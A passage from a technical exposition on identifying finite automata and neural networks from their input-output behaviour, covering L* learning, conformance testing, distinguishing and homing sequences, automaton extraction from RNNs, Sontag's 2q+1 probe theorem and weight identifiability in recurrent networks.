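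Suppose the unknown network reads a's and b's and outputs 1 if the number of a's so far is a multiple of three, and 0 otherwise. Its minimal automaton has three states. Before any input, the count is zero, so the output is 1.

L\* keeps a table in which each row corresponds to a prefix and each column to a suffix. The prefix brings the network to some state, and the suffix tests that state. Each entry is the network's output after it reads the prefix and then the suffix. If two rows differ, their prefixes lead to different states.

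The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix, and their entry is 1. The algorithm also probes every one-symbol extension of its chosen prefixes, here a and b, which give 0 and 1. A table is *closed* if the row of every extension matches the row of some chosen prefix. This one isn't, because no chosen prefix has the row 0, which a has. The algorithm adds a to the chosen prefixes and probes aa and ab. Both give 0, so the table is now closed.

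The table has two different rows, so the first hypothesis has two states. It starts in a state with output 1. On input b it stays there, and on input a it moves to a state with output 0, which it never leaves. This hypothesis fits all five probes so far. An equivalence query returns the counterexample aaa, for which the network outputs 1 and the hypothesis outputs 0.

The algorithm adds aaa and its prefixes to the chosen prefixes. Now a and aa have the same row, a single 0, but appending another a gives 0 for a and 1 for aa. The table is not *consistent*, because two prefixes with the same row should lead to the same state, and the same next symbol should then give the same row. The algorithm separates a and aa by adding the suffix a as a second column.

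| Prefix | Output | Output after one more a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 |
| aab | 0 | 1 |
| aaaa | 0 | 0 |
| aaab | 1 | 0 |

The first four prefixes are the chosen ones, and the rest are extensions. The table is closed and consistent and has three different rows. Its transitions give the correct automaton, in which a moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0), then to (0, 1), then back to (1, 0), while b leaves the state unchanged. A second equivalence query confirms that this automaton is correct.

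The run of L\* used 14 different sequences. The network gives an output after every symbol, so feeding it aaaaa, aaaba, aaba, aba and ba covers all 14. In general, if the minimal automaton has n states, the alphabet has p symbols and no counterexample is longer than m, L\* makes at most n equivalence queries and at most (p + 1) · n · (n + m(n − 1)) membership queries. Each wrong hypothesis leads to at least one new state, so at most n − 1 hypotheses can be wrong.

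### What the equivalence query supplies

Before the counterexample, the network's outputs had shown no sign of a third state. The equivalence query supplied that counterexample and, at the end, a guarantee about infinitely many untested sequences, neither of which probing alone can provide.

Combination locks show how much this help can matter. A combination-lock automaton has n states in a row. The right symbol moves it one state forward, any wrong symbol sends it back to the start, and the output changes only in the last state. With p symbols there are p^(n−1) possible combinations. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis recounts Moore's point that the experimenter has to try all of them in the worst case. Long probes don't avoid this, because the lock can open only if the combination appears in the input as an unbroken run, and an input of L symbols contains at most L runs of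 that length. The total input therefore has to grow roughly as fast as the number of combinations.

With four symbols and 43 states there are 4^42 combinations. A lock of this size is one way to build the network with a secret 42-symbol sequence, and it needs far fewer states than the formal language above. If L\* puts forward a one-state automaton that never opens, a single equivalence query returns a counterexample that contains the combination. So the small number of membership queries in Angluin's bound depends on someone else having done the search. (Most automata are not locks, and random inputs can teach a learner a great deal about a typical one.)

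### Replacing the query with a test suite

If the number of states has a known bound, an experimenter can answer the equivalence query by testing. Engineers call this *conformance testing* and use it to check whether a black box follows a specification, such as a design for a communication protocol.

If the box has a reliable reset, the method Lee and Yannakakis describe checks the specification's transitions one at a time. For each transition, the tester resets the box and feeds in a sequence that should lead to the transition's starting state, then the transition's symbol, then a sequence that separates the expected end state from other states. The tester repeats the run for each separating sequence needed. There are pn transitions, up to n − 1 separating sequences for each, and up to about 2n symbols in a run, so the suite has length of order pn³. Lee and Yannakakis report that some specifications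 need a suite of that order.

For the network that counts a's in threes, the four runs ba, aba, aaba and aaaa are enough. The five runs that L\* made contain all four. Someone who knew in advance that the network had at most three states could have skipped the final equivalence query, because the answers already ruled out every alternative.

Finding the mistake in the first hypothesis takes a slightly larger test suite. That hypothesis had two states, but the network might have three, so the tester has to allow for one extra state by inserting every symbol after each transition. This gives the runs aaa, aab, aba, abb, ba and bb, and aaa exposes the error.

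Allowing for k extra states multiplies the size of the suite by p^k, again because the extra states could form a combination lock attached to any part of an otherwise correct machine. With four symbols, ten extra states make the suite about a million times larger. A tester who has extracted a 123-state automaton from an LSTM can therefore feasibly rule out slightly larger machines, but not every machine that fits in 4,096 bits.

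### Working without a reset

Without a reset, every probe starts wherever the last one ended. In the simplest version of this problem, the experimenter knows the state diagram but not the current state, and needs a *distinguishing sequence* to find out where the machine started. In the counting example, aa is one:

| Remainder of the count at the start | Outputs on aa | Remainder at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
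| 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Identifying which of n possible states a machine started in resembles identifying a function from a list of n candidates. For functions, n − 1 fixed probes always work, but for machines there may be no solution, because a probe changes the state being tested. Suppose a machine has states 1, 2 and 3 and accepts inputs a and b. On input a, states 1 and 2 give the same output and move to the same state. States 2 and 3 do the same on input b. The first input therefore makes one of these pairs permanently impossible to tell apart, even though an experimenter could distinguish any pair with a fresh copy of the machine.

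Adaptive probing has a large advantage when a solution exists. In *Testing finite-state machines*, Lee and Yannakakis (1994) proved that the shortest fixed distinguishing sequence for some machines is exponentially long. Deciding whether a machine has one at all is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For adaptive sequences, they gave an algorithm that decides the question in polynomial time. If a sequence exists, the algorithm constructs one of length at most n(n − 1)/2 for a machine with n states, or 4,950 symbols for 100 states, and no better general bound is possible. This is a second exponential gap between fixed and adaptive probing, alongside the one for the language family, and it concerns the work of finding the probes as well as their length.

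A machine's responses may be partly random or otherwise unpredictable, as when a network's sampled output becomes its next input. For such machines, Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show in *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines* that deciding whether a fixed strategy exists is still PSPACE-complete. For adaptive strategies the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

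Often the experimenter only needs to know the machine's final state. A *homing sequence* is an input whose outputs determine the final state, whatever the initial one was. Unlike distinguishing sequences, homing sequences exist for every minimal automaton. To build one, the experimenter finds two possible current states that the outputs so far don't separate, appends a sequence that separates them, and repeats. Each round splits at least one group of unseparated states, so an automaton with n states needs at most n − 1 rounds. Each round adds at most n − 1 symbols, so (n − 1)² symbols are enough. States that merge along the way don't need to be separated.

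Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire used homing sequences to run L\* without a reset. If h is a homing sequence, the machine ends in the same state whenever h produces the same outputs, so the experimenter can treat that state as a starting point. Their algorithm keeps a separate copy of L\* for each output pattern of h. It feeds in h, then uses the outputs to select which copy makes its next membership query.

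Nobody can compute a homing sequence for an unknown machine, so the algorithm starts with a guess, h, and corrects it. If h isn't homing, two different states can follow the same output pattern, and one copy of L\* may then get different answers to the same query. That query separates the two states, so the algorithm appends it to h and starts again. Each correction increases the number of different output patterns, which can't exceed n, so there are at most n − 1 corrections. The algorithm makes some choices at random to expose such conflicts, and runs in polynomial time with high probability. It still needs equivalence queries. Every state must also be reachable from every other, because otherwise one wrong step could make part of the diagram permanently unreachable.

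Probing without a reset can recover the network's state diagram, which is slightly less than its behaviour, because the behaviour by definition begins in a fixed initial state. Yannakakis notes that without a reset a tester may be unable to verify the initial state even with the complete diagram. By the time the tester knows the diagram, the machine has already left that state.

A bound on the number of states can also partly make up for a missing reset in conformance testing. Lee and Yannakakis illustrate a 1964 method by Frederick Hennie with a three-state machine. The tester wants to observe how one state responds to both a and b, but feeding in a moves the machine away from that state. So the tester feeds in aaa and gets 0, 0, 0. The machine has now been in four states, and since it has only three, the last must repeat an earlier one. All the earlier ones gave 0 on input a, so the current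 state would too, and the tester can use the next input to try b. In general, this method makes the test exponentially long. Choosing the checks at random avoids the exponential growth, and with high probability gives a valid test of length of order pn³ + p′n⁴ log n, where p′ is the smaller of p and n.

### Extracting automata from trained networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L\* to trained LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). The networks read a sequence and either accept or reject it. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. They approximated equivalence queries by examining the networks' hidden states, so the method uses more than inputs and outputs.

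The method divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the L\* hypothesis. If the two automata disagree on a sequence, the network's output on that sequence shows which one is wrong. Either the hypothesis is wrong and the sequence is a counterexample, or the division was too coarse and the method splits a region. Because L\* adds states only in response to the network's actual outputs, the extracted automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour. But the two automata can agree and both be wrong. In one LSTM experiment, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

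The method worked well on simple languages. The Tomita grammars are a standard benchmark of seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, such as the strings that never contain 000. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven from trained GRUs, in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata of various sizes. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method recovered the exact training language from 36 of them.

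One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues' method found that the network also accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, neither of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds, which isn't surprising, since the alphabet had 38 characters and there are about three billion strings of length six alone. After three minutes L\* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

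They also trained networks on balanced parentheses mixed with letters. No finite automaton recognises this language at every nesting depth, so a finite-precision network can be right only up to some depth. Nearly every counterexample led L\* to a hypothesis that was correct one level deeper, up to depth eight. Random sampling reached only depth two for the GRU and three for the LSTM. Near the end of the GRU run, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

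More recent work often reads the automaton directly from the hidden states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for networks trained on streaming parity, where the correct output depends on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The procedure starts from the initial hidden vector, feeds in sequences, and treats each distinct hidden vector it reaches as a state. Two sequences that lead to the same vector share a state, because the network will respond identically to any later inputs. Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour, as in the toy network, which has four vectors but only two states of behaviour. An automaton extracted this way may therefore need minimising.

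All these methods assume a small alphabet. If the input is a single 32-bit number, there are about four billion possible symbols, and L\* would have to probe each one after every prefix. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles real-valued inputs by dividing them into a few classes in advance. Its method learns from recorded runs, with inputs, hidden states and outputs, instead of choosing its own probes. It arranges the runs in a tree in which inputs of the same class follow the same branch, then merges states that agree on acceptance and have similar hidden vectors. Each transition in the finished automaton is labelled with an interval of numbers instead of a symbol.

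To test this, Slimi and colleagues adapted the Tomita grammars to numbers between −10 and 10, replacing one symbol with negative numbers and the other with the rest. For all seven languages, the extracted automaton had at most four states and agreed with the network on every test sequence. However, the languages are very simple, and the classes matched the rule that the networks had learned. If two recorded runs pass through the same classes but end in different outputs, the division is too coarse and the user can try a finer one, but the records may not contain such a pair even when the division is too coarse. For example, a network that switches at −0.03 instead of 0 would treat a narrow band of inputs differently from the automaton, and Slimi and colleagues would find out only if one of their runs included a number from that band.

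## Networks with continuous weights: why 2q+1 probes can suffice

If a network's inputs and weights can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many input symbols and candidate networks, so counting states no longer bounds the number of probes needed. A bound can instead come from the number of weights, q. If the outputs depend analytically on the weights and inputs, 2q + 1 randomly chosen probes are enough to separate every pair of distinct behaviours in the class.

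A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, sine, the exponential function, tanh and the sigmoid (the S-shaped function in an LSTM's gates) are analytic. So is any function built from them by adding, multiplying and feeding one into another. If an analytic function is zero throughout a small region, it is zero everywhere. So two analytic networks that behave differently can agree on a thin set of inputs, such as a curve in a plane, but never on a whole region.

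### Sontag's theorem

Sontag came to the problem from cell signalling, where a biologist can apply a hormone in steps of different strengths and durations but can't feed in arbitrary signals. The system follows differential equations with r unknown constants. In each experiment, the biologist starts the system, applies one of the available inputs and takes a measurement. If the measurement depends analytically on the constants and on the numbers that describe the input, 2r + 1 *generic* experiments are enough to distinguish any two settings of the constants that some experiment could distinguish.

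Generic means that the choices of experiments that fail form a set of measure zero. Experiments drawn at random from a continuous range therefore succeed with probability one, and the same experiments work for all pairs of settings at once.

One of Sontag's examples is a cell that makes an enzyme. The model has five unknown constants: the starting amounts of the enzyme and its messenger RNA, their two decay rates, and an exponent that controls how production responds to the enzyme. Measuring the messenger RNA at 11 random times gives all the information that such measurements can give, but that may not be enough to find all five constants. For example, if both amounts start at 1, the RNA decays at rate ½ and the enzyme decays at rate 1, then both amounts stay at 1 whatever the exponent is. Adding a substance that binds to the enzyme upsets this balance, and Sontag proves that for any two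 settings of the constants, some experiment then tells them apart. The number of experiments is 11 in both cases, so a biologist can use the theorem without first finding out which settings are equivalent.

The theorem assumes exact measurements and a reset before each experiment. Measuring a cell often destroys it, so biologists approximate a reset by running each experiment on a different cell prepared the same way.

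### Counting dimensions

A family with a single weight w shows how the proof works. Let the output on a probe u be sin(wu). Two weights w and v give the same output on u only if wu and vu differ by a multiple of 2π or add up to an odd multiple of π. For any two different weights, this happens only at isolated values of u.

A failure consists of three probes and two different weights that give the same output on every probe. Two numbers describe the weights and three describe the probes, so each failure is a point in a five-dimensional space. Equal outputs on a probe give one equation, and each of the three equations removes one dimension, so the failures fill at most two dimensions. Ignoring the weights can't raise the dimension, so the bad choices of three probes form at most a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so a random choice misses it with probability 1.

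The general argument has the same steps. Suppose a network has q weights and there are N probes, each described by m numbers.

1. A pair of networks is a point in a space of 2q dimensions.
2. If the two networks behave differently, the difference between their outputs is an analytic function of the probe that isn't zero everywhere. The probes on which they agree therefore have dimension at most m − 1.
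3. Choices of N probes on which they agree have dimension at most N(m − 1).
4. All failures together, over all pairs of networks, have dimension at most 2q + N(m − 1), which equals Nm + 2q − N.
5. The bad choices of probes have at most this dimension too, while all choices of N probes fill Nm dimensions. If N is at least 2q + 1, the bad choices fall short by at least one dimension and have measure zero.

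Adding and subtracting dimensions in this way can fail for arbitrary sets. Sontag relies on a theorem that sets defined by analytic equations and inequalities break up into countably many smooth pieces, and the arithmetic works for those pieces.

Other versions of the problem change only the first step. To check whether an unknown network behaves like a given reference network, the experimenter needs to consider only pairs that include the reference. The set of these pairs has dimension q, so q + 1 random probes are enough. With a finite list of candidates, the set of pairs has dimension zero, and a single random probe tells all the candidates apart if the experimenter can read the answer exactly.

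### Why the bound cannot be lower

Two probes are never enough to identify the weight in the sine family. For any two nonzero probes u₁ and u₂, the weights π/(2u₂) + π/u₁ and π/(2u₂) − π/u₁ give the same outputs, because the arguments of the sine differ by 2π on u₁ and add up to π on u₂. A single weight can therefore require three probes.

For every r, Sontag constructs an analytic family with r parameters in which no set of 2r probes distinguishes all parameter values. For r = 1, a probe is a vector of three numbers, and the output is its dot product with the point (cos x, sin x, eˣ sin 2x), where x is the parameter. For any two probes, some direction is perpendicular to both, and moving the point in that direction changes neither output. As x varies, the point traces a curve, and every direction in space is the direction from one point on the curve to another. So for any two probes, there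 are two different values of x that give the same outputs.

This is a worst case over all analytic families, and many families need far fewer probes. If the output is tanh(wu) instead of sin(wu), one nonzero probe is enough, because tanh never takes the same value twice.

The factor of two is needed to rule out parameter settings that are far apart but happen to give the same outputs. If the experimenter already knows the parameters approximately, r well-chosen probes are usually enough. In the sine family, for a nonzero probe u, sin(wu) is strictly increasing or decreasing in w near the true value unless wu is an odd multiple of π/2, so one suitable probe distinguishes w from nearby values. In general, r probes give r equations in r unknowns, and if the equations are independent, there is only one solution nearby. Sontag proves that this works around most parameter values (an open, dense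 set of them), assuming only that the outputs have continuous derivatives in the parameters.

A single probe can fail near special points. Suppose a probe (u₁, u₂) returns u₁x² + u₂(x⁴ + x⁵). No single probe separates all the values of x close to zero, because each one returns the same answer for some positive and some negative x there. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) together do separate them.

### The same count for neural networks

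Sarangi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of 2*q* + 1 probes separates all behaviours in a class of analytic neural networks with *q* weights. Their proof uses the squared distance between two networks' outputs on a probe, which is an analytic function of the probe and the pair's 2*q* weights. They apply the Finite Witness Theorem, published by Tal Amir and colleagues in 2023, which shows that *a* + 1 random probes are enough to determine whether an analytic function of a probe and *a* parameters is zero on every probe. Here the parameters are the pair's weights, so *a* = 2*q* and 2*q* + 1 probes are enough.

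The count of 2q + 1 was not new, even for neural networks. Sontag proved the central step in 1996, in a paper with applications to networks of sigmoid neurons. Among other things, Sarangi and colleagues add a lower bound for actual networks. They show that 2q − 2 generic probes can fail for networks with one hidden layer of sine neurons.

The smallest case has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with a sine at both layers, which makes four weights. The networks sin(0.01 sin t) and sin(sin 2t) agree at eight points as t goes from 0 to 4π. If six suitable ones are used as probes, shifting them slightly breaks the agreement, but a small adjustment to the weights restores it, because the two networks have eight weights between them and only six equations to satisfy. A whole region of six-probe choices therefore fails, and a random choice can land in it. A guarantee for generic probes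 needs at least 2q − 1 of them, two fewer than the upper bound. A careful choice of fewer probes might still work for these networks.

### Smooth and ReLU networks

The theorem fails for functions that are merely smooth, meaning that they have derivatives of every order. In Sontag's counterexample, the parameter x and the probe u are both positive numbers. The output is zero when u is at most x and becomes nonzero, smoothly, once u passes x. A probe halfway between two parameter values separates them. But any finite set of probes gives only zeros for all parameter values above the largest probe, so it cannot distinguish those values from one another. An analytic function cannot behave like this, because it cannot be zero on an interval and nonzero later.

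A second example, in which the parameter is a point on a circle, shows that the unlimited range of x is not the cause. Sontag also proves that 2r + 1 probes work for generic smooth families, but calls such results "fairly meaningless in applications", because a family close to the one under study may lack its structure.

ReLU networks fail for a similar reason. Three ReLU neurons can produce a hat:

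ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε).

This function is zero everywhere except within ε of c, where it rises to a peak of height ε. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Hats centred at 0.55 with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 both return zero on all eleven probes, but they differ at 0.55. If there are more probes, narrower hats give the same result. This is how Sarangi and colleagues rule out a finite separating set for ReLU networks, although random probes can still identify such a network approximately. The exact guarantee also fails for recurrent ReLU networks, because one with three ReLU neurons can produce the same hats in its response to the first input.

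### From answers to properties

Separating probes determine every property of a network's behaviour, but a small change in the answers might mean a large change in the property. Sarangi and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen for *continuous* properties, which change little when the network's outputs change little on every input. They assume that the inputs and the weights lie in compact (closed and bounded) sets. For example, every weight might lie between −10 and 10. Then for any continuous property and any tolerance, some feedforward network computes the property from the 2q + 1 answers to within that tolerance, whatever the probed network's weights are.

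The proof depends on showing that nearly equal answers imply nearly equal behaviour. If this were false, there would be a sequence of networks whose answers approach those of some network f, while their behaviour stays at least a fixed distance from f's. Because the weights lie in a compact set, a subsequence converges to a network g, whose behaviour also differs from f's. But g gives exactly the same answers as f, which is impossible if the probes separate the class. The property is therefore a continuous function of the answers, and feedforward networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

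The same probes work for every property, and only the network that processes the answers has to change. The theorem also applies when the desired result is itself a function. One network can take the answers and a new input and return approximately what the probed network would output on that input, so in principle 2q + 1 answers are enough to build an emulator of the probed network.

Test accuracy on a finite test set isn't quite continuous in the weights, because it jumps whenever a tiny change in them changes a predicted label. The average squared error on the same test set is continuous.

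### Why this does not limit the effect of noise

The compactness argument proves that answers within some distance of each other imply similar behaviour, but it doesn't give that distance, which can be absurdly small. A tanh network can imitate the ReLU hat with

½ tanh(1000(x − c + 0.01)) − ½ tanh(1000(x − c − 0.01)).

This is almost exactly 1 at x = c and drops towards zero on both sides. With an output bias, such a network has seven weights, so 15 random probes separate the class. But for any 15 probes between 0 and 1, some point in that range is at least 1/32 away from all of them. If c is that point, the network's output on every probe is below 10⁻¹⁸. Setting the two output weights to zero gives another network in the class, which returns zero everywhere.

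In exact arithmetic, the 15 answers distinguish these two networks. A computer using standard 64-bit numbers rounds both tanh values to 1 or to −1 at every probe and returns zero for both networks, even though their outputs at c differ by almost 1. So the ReLU counterexample fails for the tanh network only because the experimenter can, in theory, read infinitely many decimal places. Tighter limits on the weights would rule out such steep bumps, but the theorem doesn't say how those limits would bound the error.

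Finding the weights is a further problem. Sontag notes that if any two settings of the weights are distinguishable, only the true setting fits all 2r + 1 answers perfectly. But a computer searching for the best fit may get stuck at a setting that no small change improves.

### Recurrent networks up to a fixed horizon

Neither Sontag nor Sarangi and colleagues state a theorem for recurrent networks that run in discrete steps, but one follows directly from theirs. A whole input sequence of length T can be treated as one probe, which contains TX numbers if each input contains X. The network applies its rule T times to produce the outputs y₁ to y_T. In an LSTM, a GRU or the two-neuron toy network, the rule uses only sums, products, tanh and the sigmoid, so all T outputs are analytic functions of the weights and the inputs. The network's outputs on 2q + 1 random sequences of length T therefore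 determine its outputs on every sequence of up to T steps.

The number of sequences doesn't depend on the horizon, because the network uses the same weights at every step. For a horizon of 4,200 instead of 42, the sequences have to be a hundred times longer, but there don't have to be more of them. (Covering all lengths at once takes a further argument.)

For an analytic network, 2q+1 probes can suffice even though combination locks require an exponential search. This is because weights that make the network respond to one particular sequence also change its outputs on almost every other real-valued sequence. Like the edges of the tanh bump, those changes may be far too small to measure.

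The random sequences must also consist of real numbers. A language model's inputs are usually *one-hot* vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the current token and zeros everywhere else. With six tokens, there are only finitely many sequences of length 42 (6^42), so they have measure zero among all real-valued sequences. A generic choice of probes includes none of them, and the theorem would hold even if every choice of token probes failed. Similarly, in the sine family, w and w + 2π give the same answer on every whole number, so even infinitely many whole-number probes fail, although three random real numbers succeed.

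Some differences between LSTMs can't be detected with token sequences. The entries of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, so raising all the input weights of a first-layer gate neuron by 0.5 and lowering its bias by 0.5 doesn't change the outputs on any token sequence, though it does on most real-valued ones. This difference is harmless for someone who will only run the network on tokens. Random real-valued probes also determine the responses to tokens, because the guarantee covers token sequences too. But if an experimenter can only feed in tokens, for instance through a text interface, the theorem doesn't imply that 2q + 1 token sequences determine the responses to the rest. Herrmann and colleagues avoid this restriction because they run the networks themselves, and their encoders learn real-valued probes.

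### What the number is for a small LSTM

The LSTMs that Herrmann and colleagues trained on formal languages have six inputs: the four letters and markers for the start and end of a string. They also have six outputs. Their weights add up as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | 4 × 32 × (6 + 32 + 2) | 5,120 |
| Second layer | 4 × 32 × (32 + 32 + 2) | 8,448 |
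| Output | 6 × (32 + 1) | 198 |
| Total | | 13,766 |

The factor of 4 is for the four gates, and the 2 in each bracket is for the two biases of each gate neuron. The size of one encoder that Herrmann and colleagues tested confirms the total. This encoder feeds all the weights into a layer of 128 neurons, and its reported 1,797,264 parameters are 128 × 13,766 plus 35,216 for everything else.

For the language LSTMs, q = 13,766, so the theorem's 2q+1 is 27,533 sequences. The LSTMs that classify handwritten digits have 16 inputs and 10 outputs, which gives them 15,178 weights and raises the number of sequences to 30,357. Checking whether an unknown language LSTM behaves like one given LSTM would take 13,767 sequences.

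The two biases of each gate neuron affect the network only through their sum, so merging them removes 256 weights from the language LSTM and lowers the number of probe sequences required to 27,021.

The theorem's bound also doesn't depend on how much information each answer contains. A sequence of 42 steps returns 42 × 6 = 252 numbers, but it counts as one probe. Sontag points out that additional measurements may add nothing, for example if they are copies of each other. If each probe returned p measurements that were independent in the right sense, it would remove p dimensions instead of one, and about 2r/p + 1 probes would be enough, or about 110 sequences for the language LSTM. But the outputs of a recurrent network don't always provide independent information. If two networks first differ at step 42, the outputs from the first 41 steps don't distinguish them.

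A finite list of networks needs far fewer than 27,533 probes. Herrmann and colleagues saved nine snapshots of each of 1,000 language LSTMs during training, giving a list of 9,000 networks. If they all behave differently, 8,999 fixed probes are always enough, even if the probes have to be token sequences. With real-valued inputs and exact readings, one random sequence would be enough, because each of the about 40 million pairs of networks agrees only on a set of sequences of measure zero, and the union of these sets also has measure zero.

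The number of sequences needed depends heavily on the assumption that outputs are read exactly. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the 13,766 weights have at most 2^440,512 settings. Because this list is also finite, one sequence with exact outputs would in theory separate all the different behaviours on it. But if the outputs are 32-bit numbers too, one sequence returns only 252 × 32 = 8,064 bits. If all the settings behaved differently, identifying one of them would take at least 55 sequences, because fewer could not carry enough information. The true minimum under rounding could be lower, because many settings behave identically, or much higher, because rounding can hide differences in behaviour.

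### Reading the hidden layers

Sarangi and colleagues reduce the number of probes to the maximal width plus one by recording every hidden neuron of a feedforward network as well as the outputs. The maximal width is the size of the largest layer, counting the input layer but not the output layer.

The method solves one layer at a time. Each neuron applies the activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. If the activation function never takes the same value twice, the experimenter can invert it to recover that sum. The inputs are also known, because they are the previous layer's recorded values. Each probe therefore gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. A neuron with 32 inputs has 33 unknowns, so 33 probes are enough, and the same 33 probes work for every neuron in the network.

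A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,441 weights. Under the general theorem, 2,883 probes are enough to identify its behaviour when only the outputs are recorded. If the hidden layers are also recorded, 33 probes are enough, and they identify the weights as well as the behaviour.

The guarantee for 2q+1 probes additionally requires that the activation be analytic, not be a polynomial, and never repeat a value. Tanh and the sigmoid meet these conditions, but sine does not. The guarantee covers almost all weight settings. One exception is when two neurons in a layer always return the same value, because no recording can then show how the next layer divides its weight between them.

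Sarangi and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not require the condition on repeated values and holds for every weight setting in any layered analytic network. The number of probes is then one more than the sum of q and the number of weights in the largest layer, or 2,498 in the example. For stacks of attention layers (the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the others), the bound is d(2H + 1) + 1 probes, where d is the length of a token's vector and H is the largest number of attention heads in a layer. They also used the idea to build HiddenProbe, an encoder that predicted properties of networks better than a comparable encoder that reads only the outputs.

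The bound for feedforward networks can't be lower in general. In a tanh network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output has m incoming weights and a bias. With only m probes, we have m equations for these m + 1 unknowns. For almost every such network, some small change to the weights and bias changes the network's behaviour without changing any of the recorded values.

The same method carries over to simple recurrent networks, where every time step gives a new equation. In the toy network, the run on the inputs 1, 1, 0 is already enough. Let neuron a receive the input with weight p, its own previous value with weight r and the previous value of b with weight s. After undoing the tanh, the three steps of the run give

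p = 1, p + 0.762r = 1, and 0.762r + 0.642s = 0.

The only solution is p = 1, r = 0 and s = 0, which are the true weights. For neuron b, the right-hand sides are 0, 0.762 and 0.762, and the solution is 0, 1 and 0. The recorded outputs then give the output weights, 1 and −1. A single three-step run therefore recovers all eight weights, whereas the general theorem uses 17 sequences if the experimenter sees only the outputs.

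An LSTM is harder to identify because it multiplies the values of different gates together before they reach the hidden state. An experimenter who records only the hidden state and the memory cells can't directly recover the gate values from those products. Each gate neuron in the second layer of the language LSTM has 65 unknowns: 64 weights and the sum of its two biases. If the gate values are also available, two sequences of 42 steps give 84 equations for each neuron, which is enough if 65 of them are independent.

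## When behaviour determines the weights

Recording the hidden neurons can reveal a network's weights, but for simple recurrent networks the outputs alone are usually enough. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, consider networks of the form

h_t = σ(Ah_{t-1} + Bu_t), y_t = Ch_t, with h_0 = 0.

This is the toy network's design, with u_t for the input, A for the recurrent weights, B for the input weights, C for the output weights and a general function σ in place of tanh. Albertini and Sontag prove that if two such networks have generic weights and the same behaviour, they have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to reordering the neurons and flipping their signs. Flipping a neuron's sign means reversing the sign of every weight that connects it to the inputs, the outputs and the other neurons.

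A network with n neurons therefore has 2ⁿn! versions. For n = 2, these are the eight settings of the toy network, and for n = 32 there are about 10^45. Herrmann and colleagues warn that networks can compute the same function by different algorithms. This warning doesn't apply within this class, because all the versions carry out the same computation under different labels.

The question arose for feedforward networks, when Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether these were their only symmetries. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that they are for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, extended the result to recurrent networks, first in continuous time and then in the discrete time considered here.

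### Why linear networks are different

If σ is the identity, the network is linear and its behaviour does not determine its weights. For any invertible matrix T, replacing A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT turns the hidden state h into T⁻¹h, but the output is still CT·T⁻¹h = Ch. T has n² entries, so there is a continuous family of equivalent weight settings instead of a finite set. With one neuron, for example, doubling the input weight and halving the output weight leaves the output the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates this freedom in a two-layer linear network, where a random walk through the weights keeps changing the hidden values but not the output.

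In a nonlinear network, the replacement works if σ(Tz) = Tσ(z) for every vector z. For tanh, this holds only when T does nothing more than reorder neurons and flip signs. Other matrices fail because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), and mixing two neurons before applying tanh gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. ReLU allows positive scaling, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), so the behaviour of a ReLU network can determine its weights at best up to a positive scale factor for each neuron.

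This doesn't prove that two networks with the same behaviour must be related by some matrix T. Proving that requires conditions on σ, the weights and the initial state.

### What each condition rules out

The discrete-time theorem has six conditions:

- σ is smooth and odd, has a nonzero slope at zero, and has infinitely many nonzero derivatives there. Tanh qualifies, but polynomials don't. With σ(z) = z + z³, three neurons with input weights 1, 2 and 3 and output weights 5, −4 and 1 cancel exactly on every first input. (If σ isn't odd, sign flips no longer preserve the behaviour. In continuous time, Albertini and Sontag prove that only reordering then remains.)
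- Every row of B is nonzero, so every neuron receives some input directly. This excludes the toy network, because neuron b receives input only through a. The toy network's eight settings are nevertheless the only two-neuron tanh networks with its behaviour, so the condition is stricter than necessary.
- No two rows of B are equal or opposite. This excludes twins. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, they always have the same value, and only the sum of their output weights matters. Output weights of 1 and 1 are then equivalent to 5 and −3.
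- Every neuron has a nonzero weight to at least one output. This excludes neurons that have no effect on the output, whose incoming weights could be anything.
- The columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(n−1)B span all n dimensions. Control theorists call this *controllability*. In a linear network, it means that suitable inputs can bring the hidden state to any value. It excludes, for example, two neurons with one input and no recurrent connections.
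- Both networks start at zero. An unknown initial state would add n more numbers to identify.

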